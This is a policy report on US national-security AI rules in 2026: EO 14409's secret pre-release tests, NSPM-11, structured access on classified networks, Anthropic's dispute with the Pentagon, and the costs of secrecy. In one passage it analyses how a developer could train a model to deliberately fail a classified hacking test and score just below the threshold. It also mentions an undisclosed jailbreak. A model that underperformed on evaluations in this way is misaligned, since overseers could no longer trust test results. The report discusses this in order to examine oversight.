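Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September. Neither the companies nor the government has to reveal the results of a review or even whether one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process was "productive". His statement confirms at least one review, but OpenAI has an interest in appearing cooperative, and the statement does not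 show what the NSA learned.

EO 14409 also sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA among its partners. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, verify them, and get repairs to those who need them first. Through it, a small utility can see findings it could not have produced itself. The NSA also learns of flaws before they are repaired, and the order does not forbid the agency from exploiting them in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so its size is uncertain.

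### What NSPM-11 orders

An army needs more than pre-release testing of a company's model to be ready to use it. Three days after EO 14409, the president signed NSPM-11, which covers what military and intelligence agencies should do with AI themselves. In an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen sees a shift from the Biden administration, which routed the testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, to the new memorandum, which has the security agencies build their own means of testing. He adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. CAISI has kept its agreements, though, so the agencies' own testing adds to civilian testing without replacing it.

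These are the main orders on teaching, testing and research in the White House memorandum. The dates follow from its deadlines of 90 and 120 days:

| Subject | Who is responsible | What they have to do | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | White House science adviser and budget director | Include an AI test range in a plan for computing facilities, if there is money for it | 3 September 2026 |
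| Curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Pentagon | Develop and implement it | 3 October 2026 |
| Reserve of outside experts | Federal personnel office | Begin efforts to establish it | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard test methods | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | Submit them to the White House for review | 3 October 2026 |
| Research on dependable AI | All the agencies concerned | Give it priority | None |

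The curriculum aims to teach staff to use AI systems within the rules and to keep them up to date on what the newest systems can and cannot do. The second aim is close to what safety researchers offer when they brief officers. How well the curriculum works will depend on the teaching, because Horowitz and Kahn's experiment suggests that people with a little knowledge of AI may trust it too much.

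The reserve is meant to bring people from outside government into national-security work on AI when agencies need them. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls them "top non-governmental experts". They could supply the tacit skill that agencies find hard to buy. The memorandum does not specify whether a reservist could refuse a particular task, publish afterwards or keep working for an AI company. A safety researcher would need to know all three before joining, because the work could range from helping after an accident to helping select targets.

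Standard test methods would let one agency rely on another's results. They are also supposed to cover what the memorandum calls conformity verification and sustainment, which in practice should mean checking that a system still matches the version that passed the tests and keeping it that way. This matters for AI bought from a company because an update can change how a model behaves. An air force might approve a model in March and find in June that the new version answers the same question differently. The methods will have classification levels, so outsiders may see only some of them.

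The research order covers steerability, reliability, robustness and controllability. The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining that performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not meant for, and controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it. A targeting program that works in forests but fails in the desert lacks robustness, and if nobody can tell that it is failing, it also lacks controllability.

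Safety researchers study all four properties, but none of the definitions covers whether the objectives are good. The memorandum addresses that separately by requiring AI use to respect the Constitution, the law and civil liberties, and by making commanders responsible for this.

### What had appeared by the end of 2026

NSPM-11 also told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, by 3 September. Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon's emerging capabilities office, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that an update was already expected and could make the directive easier for the public to understand. In July, Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* and complained that people could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. No revised directive seems to have become public by the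 beginning of December.

The curriculum and the reserve do not seem to have been made public either. The agencies may still have met their deadlines. The personnel office only had to begin work on a reserve, and a course for intelligence staff could be running unannounced. The test methods had to reach the White House by 3 October and be published afterwards only "where appropriate". The memorandum also has a classified annex, so part of the answer will stay secret for years.

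Some agencies have reorganised. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), the NSA planned a new centre for AI as part of changes that would start in October and finish in January 2027. The CIA opened an Office of Corporate Partnerships as a single point of contact for companies, which gives developers a clearer route into the agency. The office has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency would take "smart risks" because it could not wait for a risk-free approach. Since the office was built to speed up buying, it may not be the best place for developers to send a warning that a product should be delayed.

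The Pentagon also issued rules for software written with AI, effective 8 September. They are not known to be a response to NSPM-11, but they are an example of safety knowledge becoming instructions that staff must follow. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat code from an AI model as "unverified input" and review it about as rigorously as code written by a person. A human must approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, so that they can find the software involved if a model turns out to have a flaw.

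Under the same rules, a company that provides an AI coding service must guarantee that it will not share the department's data or prompts or use them to train models for outsiders. The department has good reason to insist on this, but developers normally find many of their models' mistakes by studying how customers use them, and they will see less of how the department does. A company may therefore learn little from the Pentagon's programmers unless someone reports a fault, even though the Pentagon benefits from what the company learned from millions of civilian users.

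AI products are the largest thing the armed forces receive from developers. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Pentagon has since added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its general AI service for staff.

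### A nuclear agency helps a developer

Security agencies also share knowledge with developers. NSPM-11 encourages agencies to share intelligence about threats with AI companies, help them vet staff, and protect their data centres and models from theft. The best example of such help is a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked on it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, before NSPM-11 was issued.

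Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) relied on each other to develop a classifier that detects worrying conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic knew how to build one but could not tell which technical questions would really help someone make a bomb, since much of that knowledge is secret. The NNSA had the knowledge but did not run a chatbot. Its experts began testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in 2024. They then listed signs that separate a worrying conversation from a harmless one about nuclear power, medicine or policy, in a form that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, tested it on several hundred invented prompts, and reviewed the results with the NNSA.

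Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier was 96% accurate in these early tests. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and did not wrongly flag any harmless ones. If both figures describe the same set of prompts, roughly three-quarters of them must have been dangerous, because missed dangerous prompts were the only errors. The share is far smaller in real conversations, where nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about uranium is a student, an engineer or someone following the news.

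This makes false alarms the harder problem. A classifier can get a few hundred harmless prompts right and still wrongly flag one in every few hundred. Suppose people have a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, Anthropic's reviewers would have to sort through 5,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real cases. Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations and said that early results were good, but it also reported some false alarms, for example when users discussed events in the Middle East. The accuracy figures come from Anthropic, and the invented prompts may have been easier to judge than a careful spy's questions.

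The project is still a good example of how to share dangerous knowledge. The NNSA and Anthropic shared a list narrow enough for its purpose, without the NNSA having to explain how to build a weapon or Anthropic having to send it users' conversations for the tests. The list is sensitive too, because a weapon-maker who read it would know what to avoid asking. The agency's experts also learned what information a frontier model could provide about their subject, which would have been useful even if Anthropic had never built a classifier.

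### Teaching material for defence users

Some teaching material is written for armed forces from the start, such as a British set of military AI ethics cards produced with Dstl. Officers can use the cards to discuss a decision together without knowing how a neural network works. However, they can have an excellent discussion about responsibility without ever having been shown how the systems they use fail.

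American commands are planning broader training. In November 2026, Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the US Air Force's equipment, published a strategy to teach people in every role the basics of data and AI, with separate career tracks for specialists. According to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*, the command calls the technology "super intelligence" throughout because the president ordered agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" in most documents. The new name is unhelpful in training that should teach people when to doubt a machine.

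The command's plan has four phases, and staff must meet the conditions of each before starting the next. They first spend about six months listing their data, their uses of AI and the skills they lack. They then set up an office and a board to oversee AI before the training phase begins. The plan is dated 1 September 2026, so the training is unlikely to start before March 2027. Knowing how a command uses AI before designing a course is sensible, but staff who already have chatbots on their computers will use them untrained until then.

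To find out whether cards or courses work, a command would have to look at what people do afterwards. It could give the cards to half of the teams that buy software, then compare how often each half requests a test in realistic conditions or rejects a product. The West Point study could not isolate the effect of teaching, but the Air Force command could do better with little extra effort. It plans to record every use of AI in a central registry before the training begins, which will give it a baseline. If it trained some of its centers a few months before others, it could see whether the trained centers reported more faults.

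## Can access be limited and conditions of use enforced?

A developer that supplies an AI model to an army can try to control how the army uses it by choosing who gets access, monitoring their use, withholding some of the model's abilities and writing conditions into the contract. Most of these controls work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Defence customers often want to run it on theirs, and since June 2026 US policy has been that no supplier should be able to switch off a system US forces depend on.

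### Using a model without holding it

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues that developers of risky models should let people use the models without giving them the model files, which they could copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens only some rooms of a building.

Structured access needs controls on who may use the model and for what. A developer can build these into the software, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests, or into its procedures, for example by turning away anyone who wants the model for medical diagnosis. Structured access also needs controls on copying and alteration, because a user who can retrain the model can remove the refusals. Limiting how many questions each customer may ask slows distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's answers.

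Shevlane thinks withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft published the model without the code that produces its text, because they worried about offensive replies. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found the missing code elsewhere, and then they could use it without restriction. Much safety knowledge is just as hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

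Some findings can still be shared in a controlled way. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send a developer their analysis software, and the developer would run it on its private model and return the results. A safety institute could instead keep its test questions private, run them on an army's model and report the score. The army would learn how its system performs without getting a test set it could train on. But if the model is on a secret network, either the institute has to bring its questions onto that network, where the army could copy them, or the army has to let the model leave it.

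### What still works on a classified network

A classified network is cut off from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, states that once Claude was running on such a network, the company had no access to the model, could not operate filters or monitoring systems, and could not see what anyone asked. The Pentagon got Claude through other companies' platforms, and Anthropic could influence the model only before the government tested and installed it.

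This is how the main tools of structured access change under an arrangement like that:

| Tool | On the developer's own service | On the customer's classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The developer checks each customer | The customer decides which of its staff get access |
| Logging | The developer can spot misuse and block the user | The customer keeps the records and need not share them |
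| Staged release | The developer can start with a few users and stop if something goes wrong | The developer can delay a delivery but not take one back |
| Different safeguards for different users | The developer can change a filter at any time | Trained refusals stay in the model, but the customer runs any filters |
| Contract terms | The developer can detect a breach and end access | The terms still apply, but the developer may never hear of a breach |

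Trained refusals are the most durable restriction because they are part of the model's weights, but they are crude. A refusal to discuss missile guidance affects an engineer defending a city as much as one attacking it, and a model on a secret network has no independent way to check which engineer is using it.

Shevlane mentions software keys that expire, which would let a developer withdraw access even to a copy of a model on someone else's computer. He considers them less secure than keeping the model in the developer's own data centre. They have a worse drawback for an army, because a key could expire in the middle of a battle.

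### Who gets the most capable models

Developers have gone further in offering different access to different users in cybersecurity than in any other field. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find software flaws, before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose the members, which included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and several dozen other organisations that build or maintain important software. It was not offering the model to the public.

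OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began two months earlier, mostly gives approved users fewer refusals. Individuals prove who they are, and companies apply for their teams. Those OpenAI accepts can get help with security work that its filters might otherwise block. Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme for cyber defenders, also offers less restrictive safeguards to approved users. OpenAI's approach can reach a small security firm that Anthropic would never invite, but it relies more on its checks to catch impostors.

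Military units that protect networks do the kind of work these programmes support. But a cyber command may use the same staff for defence and attack, and an identity check cannot show which an officer will do. If the developer runs the model itself, it could find out from the logs; otherwise it would have to trust the officer. EO 14409 also gives officials a say, alongside the developer, in who gets early access to covered frontier models.

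American defence officials want Mythos despite their quarrel with its maker. In May Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024. It built a family of models, Claude Gov, for national-security agencies. These models handle secret documents that ordinary versions of Claude might refuse to work with. In 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed to a two-year deal worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usage policy for these customers but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It told the court that the Pentagon had known about and accepted these limits for more than a year.

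In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion at length, describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that he accept such a term by 27 February. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced on social media that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and on 3 March he signed the formal decision. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

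Michael wrote most of the justification. Besides the refusal, he cited Anthropic's ability to change its models and questions that one of its executives had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a secret operation abroad. Press reports in the court record link these questions to Palantir, a defence software company, and to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the questions made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood them.

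Besides ending a contract, the designation let Hegseth stop defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. He used a 2018 law that Congress had passed with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE in mind. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from buying it. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier use of this power. Notice & Comment, a law journal's blog, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

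The law requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and normally to give the company notice and 30 days to reply. Hegseth claimed an urgent need to act. Yet his department kept Claude available for military use for up to six months. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used it to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed.

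### Two courts reach different results

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She saw no real basis for believing the company would sabotage its model.

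Anthropic challenged the designation under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they considered the harm to Anthropic financial and fairly contained, whereas a suspension would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her two colleagues worried about how unpredictable AI models are.

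Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority took "manipulate" to include a supplier's open efforts to make its product refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

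Anthropic argued that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use one version forever. This is a fair point about software that improves every few months, but a weaker reason to fear a sudden failure in combat, because the government tests each new version before installing it.

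The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. They thought Hegseth could cut ties with the company completely without examining every contractor's use of Claude. They said any failure to give early notice was harmless because Anthropic had since replied to the evidence and Hegseth had turned it down again in June.

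Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" show Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, which would not include an honest, openly stated restriction. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The two rulings can both stand because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law she applied. In practice, the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out.

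On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Seventeen former national-security officials supported the request. A think tank aligned with President Trump opposed it (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*), as did the government on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

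In late November the request was still pending and the designation was in force. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two prohibitions the court described, and he did not explain the difference.

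### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's post. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes. The agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and forbids using the models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using its models to monitor Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

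OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. On paper, it therefore kept more technical control than Anthropic said it had. Its limit on weapons is weaker, though, because the contract requires human control over a weapon only as long as Pentagon policy does.

Google's classified agreement, signed in April, reportedly allows any lawful government purpose. It is said to state that the models are not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Such a clause informs officers of the company's preferences but gives the company little to enforce. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified work even before the Anthropic talks failed. These companies had seen, or would soon see,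 the consequences of refusing, so their agreement to the terms is weak evidence that they thought the restrictions unnecessary.

### Who should decide?

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to pay for a war, but nobody elected Anthropic's directors. If each supplier could choose which lawful missions its products served, an army would fight under rules that many companies wrote and could change at will. Soldiers might also discover the limits of their tools only during a mission. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, who feared that Anthropic would go beyond objecting and alter the software so that it no longer worked as the Pentagon expected.

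Anthropic complains that officials used a law meant for saboteurs to punish it for stating its terms openly. It does not dispute that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and refuse their terms. It argued that a real saboteur would have signed whatever the Pentagon asked and done the damage in secret. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials who backed Anthropic warned that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

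The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company. It doesn't show that a company has to sell for every lawful use, any more than an architect has to accept a lawful commission to design a prison. It also assumes that elected representatives have decided what is lawful. Where Congress has passed no rule, "any lawful use" largely means any use the executive allows. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, and Amodei's concern about surveillance was that the law still allows so much of it.

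A private restriction is a weak protection for the public. Anthropic's terms barred some uses of Claude, but the Pentagon then turned to other suppliers. An act of Congress on autonomous weapons or on buying Americans' data would bind every supplier and every later president until Congress changed it, and voters could remove the legislators who passed it.

The ruling probably matters most to smaller companies. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, yet in November it went public valued at almost $2 trillion. A firm with one product and one large defence contractor as a customer could not survive such a loss. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors unsure what now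 counts as a risk.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June, while the case was before the judges, the president made the Pentagon's position general policy. The White House memorandum orders military and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system their staff depend on for missions. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade such a system, or to change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier's promise never to interfere would not be enough, because the memorandum requires that the supplier be unable to do so.

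An air force would not accept a jet that its manufacturer could ground by remote control, and military users have similar reasons to object to a service that a company can cut off. The company might do so because of a billing dispute, a change of owner or a staff protest, and a hacker who broke into the company might do the same.

The same rule works against the developer's power to withdraw access, which is the most useful part of structured access. If a developer runs a filter beside its model in a classified cloud and the filter blocks a request during an operation, the developer has prevented a use of the system. To comply, the developer would probably have to get the filter approved in advance or let the government turn it off. The cloud arrangement that OpenAI described in February seems hard to reconcile with the memorandum unless the government approved the filtering in advance or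 can turn it off.

Under another clause, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The clause also applies to subcontractors. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists it among the main points for AI suppliers. The memorandum does not define a pattern. "Repeatedly" suggests that one refusal should not count, but the agency heads who want the product also judge the supplier's conduct.

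Those policies ban unlawful surveillance, so in theory an agency could drop a supplier for helping with it. An agency that ordered the surveillance is unlikely to do so.

Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The permitted reasons include testing and sharing threat intelligence. An agency could therefore stop buying a company's models but keep exchanging safety findings with it. However, this clause is separate from the power used to designate Anthropic, and an exception to one does not lift the other.

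### What is left of conditional sharing

A developer can still decide what to hand over and when. It can decline a contract, offer an older model, or train a model to refuse certain requests and show the government exactly which ones before anyone relies on it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes training in refusals riskier, because the majority treated built-in restrictions as a possible supply-chain risk even when the supplier was open about them.

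The memorandum also seems to allow conditions that give the supplier no control over the system. A contract could require the army to keep complete logs and show them to its own inspector general, to report serious failures to the developer, and not to pass the model on. If an officer used the model to compile files on protesters, the developer could not stop him, but an inspector could find out. This safeguard depends on inspectors being independent enough to act on what they find.

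The memorandum's ban on off-switches covers only systems that people depend on for missions. A model with reduced safeguards, lent to a government laboratory for a month of tests, should fall outside the ban unless someone starts using it for operations. Developers can still insist on withdrawing the model at the end of the month, and have good reason to put that date in writing.

The memorandum changes little for a researcher giving a briefing, since nobody can withdraw shared knowledge anyway. Her listeners could promise not to use her methods for targeting, but she would have almost no way to check that they kept the promise.

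### When teaching a foreign army needs a licence

An American researcher who teaches a foreign army may also face government conditions on what she shares. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the main US rules on arms exports, require State Department approval for a "defense service". This includes helping foreign persons to design, develop, test, repair, operate or use a defence article, an item on the US government's list of military equipment, software and data. It also includes military advice and formal or informal military training of foreign forces. The requirement applies whether the teaching happens in the United States or abroad.

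These rules do not treat information in the public domain as controlled technical data. The public domain is, roughly, published information that anyone can get, for example from bookshops, libraries, patents or open conferences in the United States. It also includes fundamental research at American universities, if the researchers would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on publication. A researcher therefore does not need an arms-export licence to publish a general paper on why image-recognition models fail in the desert, even though foreign officers will read it.

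The exemption covers the information, though, and not the help. The regulations state that a defence service needs approval even if everything the American relies on is already public. These examples show roughly where that puts a researcher who works on AI failures:

| What she does | Does she need approval? |
|---|---|
| Briefs the US Air Force with no foreigners present | No |
| Gives a talk on published work at a US conference open to anyone, with French officers in the audience | Generally no |
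| Helps the French air force test a weapon's targeting software, using only published methods | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Gives a French combat unit a private course on the limits of AI | Possibly, if the course counts as military training or advice |

The last case is the hardest, because the same general lesson on automation bias could be given to hospital staff. She could ask the State Department for an advisory opinion before she goes. For regular work she would normally need a technical assistance agreement, which the department approves and which limits who else may receive the help. Such an agreement is easier to enforce than a usage policy, because breaking the rules can be a crime.

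University researchers can be prosecuted for sharing controlled data. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after giving Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to data from a US Air Force project on drones. Because the data was controlled and came from a military contract, the case does not set a precedent against teaching published work.

The rules also depend on the country. The State Department's policy is to refuse approval for China and Russia. Since 2024, approved organisations in Australia and the United Kingdom have been able to receive many defence services without a separate licence, so an American could help a British defence laboratory test a targeting system with much less paperwork than helping a French one would require.

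## What is lost when safety findings are kept secret?

Arms-export rules mostly don't restrict published research, but much of what governments learn from testing AI is never published. The clearest case is the scheme under EO 14409, which gives the US government early access to models with strong hacking skills. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, and officials have also withheld the rules for running the scheme. The government has better reasons to hide the tests than the rules.

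### Why classify a test?

A developer that can read a test can train its model on it. This usually raises the score, but EO 14409 also gives companies a reason to score low, because the government may hold a model that scores above the threshold for up to 30 days before anyone else gets it. A company that wants to avoid this delay could train its model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping its other hacking skills. If it knew the threshold, it could aim to score just below it. The scheme is voluntary, so the company could also decline to take part, but a low score would look better than declining.

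Publication could help hostile states too. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticises the order heavily but accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the test covered attacks on web servers and email but not on the controllers that run water pumps, a foreign agency that read it would learn of that gap in American testing. Some test tasks may also contain real, unrepaired flaws that attackers could exploit on the day of publication.

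These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the threshold. They give little reason to hide who runs the scheme, how a company enters it or how officials choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

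Defenders of the secrecy also argue that the rules will keep changing. According to KQ2, a local American news outlet, some in Washington think fixed rules for such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. That is a reason to revise the rules often, but officials could still date and publish each version.

### The unpublished framework

EO 14409 does not classify the framework itself, the document that sets out how companies and the government deal with each other. On 3 August a White House official said it was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as adding that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the final text with invited companies. Uninvited companies, outside researchers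 and allied governments had to guess its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Two weeks later the group narrowed its request further.

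On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

| Record | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber information, and confidential government advice |
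| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Confidential government advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cyber law, and confidential business information |

The national-security exemption protects only properly classified information, so it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Someone may have classified the framework afterwards, as the rules sometimes allow, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

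The government has a better argument for withholding the partners' names. It says it took the names from confidential customer lists, and a bank may not want attackers to know which model it uses for defense. But officials could publish how they choose partners without naming any.

The framework may also contain very little. A columnist at Semafor argued that the government isn't hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The framework's seven-page length is consistent with that view but doesn't prove it, since a document that short can still give officials a lot of power.

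### Mistakes nobody outside can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, describes two mistakes the NSA could make. The agency could classify a harmless model as a covered one, which would needlessly delay the product, or it could pass a dangerous model, which would go on sale without the safeguards it needed.

Published tests contain mistakes too, but readers can allow for them. For example, UK AISI admitted a setup error in its Zero Energy tests, so readers could treat the results with more caution. If the same error occurred in a classified test, few people outside the team that made it could notice it.

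The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly build the classified tests that determine the threshold, but the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models cross it. Liu objects that experts outside the government cannot check the result. The NSA also has an interest in models that are good at hacking, because part of its job is to break into foreign networks. No public evidence shows that this interest has influenced a decision, but such evidence would be hard to find under the present arrangement.

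A developer is in nearly the same position as the public. One that suspects officials let a rival's similar model through can't see the tests or compare the results. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* adds that the order does not require a way to challenge a designation. Liu expects some developers to stay out as a result, and the NSA would then miss the models it most wants to examine.

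Companies may not feel free to stay out of the framework, though. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that if federal contracts come to depend on taking part, the framework could become an industry standard without the public procedures that normally come with regulation. Smaller companies would find it hardest to comply. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they also worry that customers will prefer the large companies' closed models because these appear to have government approval.

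### What other developers do not learn

A secret safety finding can leave other companies unprepared, as a June export order shows. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models because of a security concern that the department did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) includes a letter in which five Democratic senators write that the concern was later described as a narrow jailbreak, without naming who described it that way.

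A jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes works on others, so every developer had reason to test for this one. Publishing the method on 12 June would have been reckless if nobody had fixed the problem. Officials could still have told other developers about it in confidence and publicly described the general type of attack a few weeks later. They may have told other developers, but there is no public record of it.

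Security staff at hospitals and water companies have even less chance of a private briefing. Hickok points out that many of the people who defend American infrastructure will not know what the classified tests found. Without security clearance, even a developer's own engineers may not know. She also cites news reports that the administration asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. A hospital that can't see either set of government results has to rely on what the seller tells it.

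### Complaints from Congress and outside groups

The five senators called the administration's approach "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions included whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could contest a decision. One of the five, Mark Warner, thought more of this should be public even though he is used to handling secrets as vice-chair of the committee that oversees the intelligence agencies.

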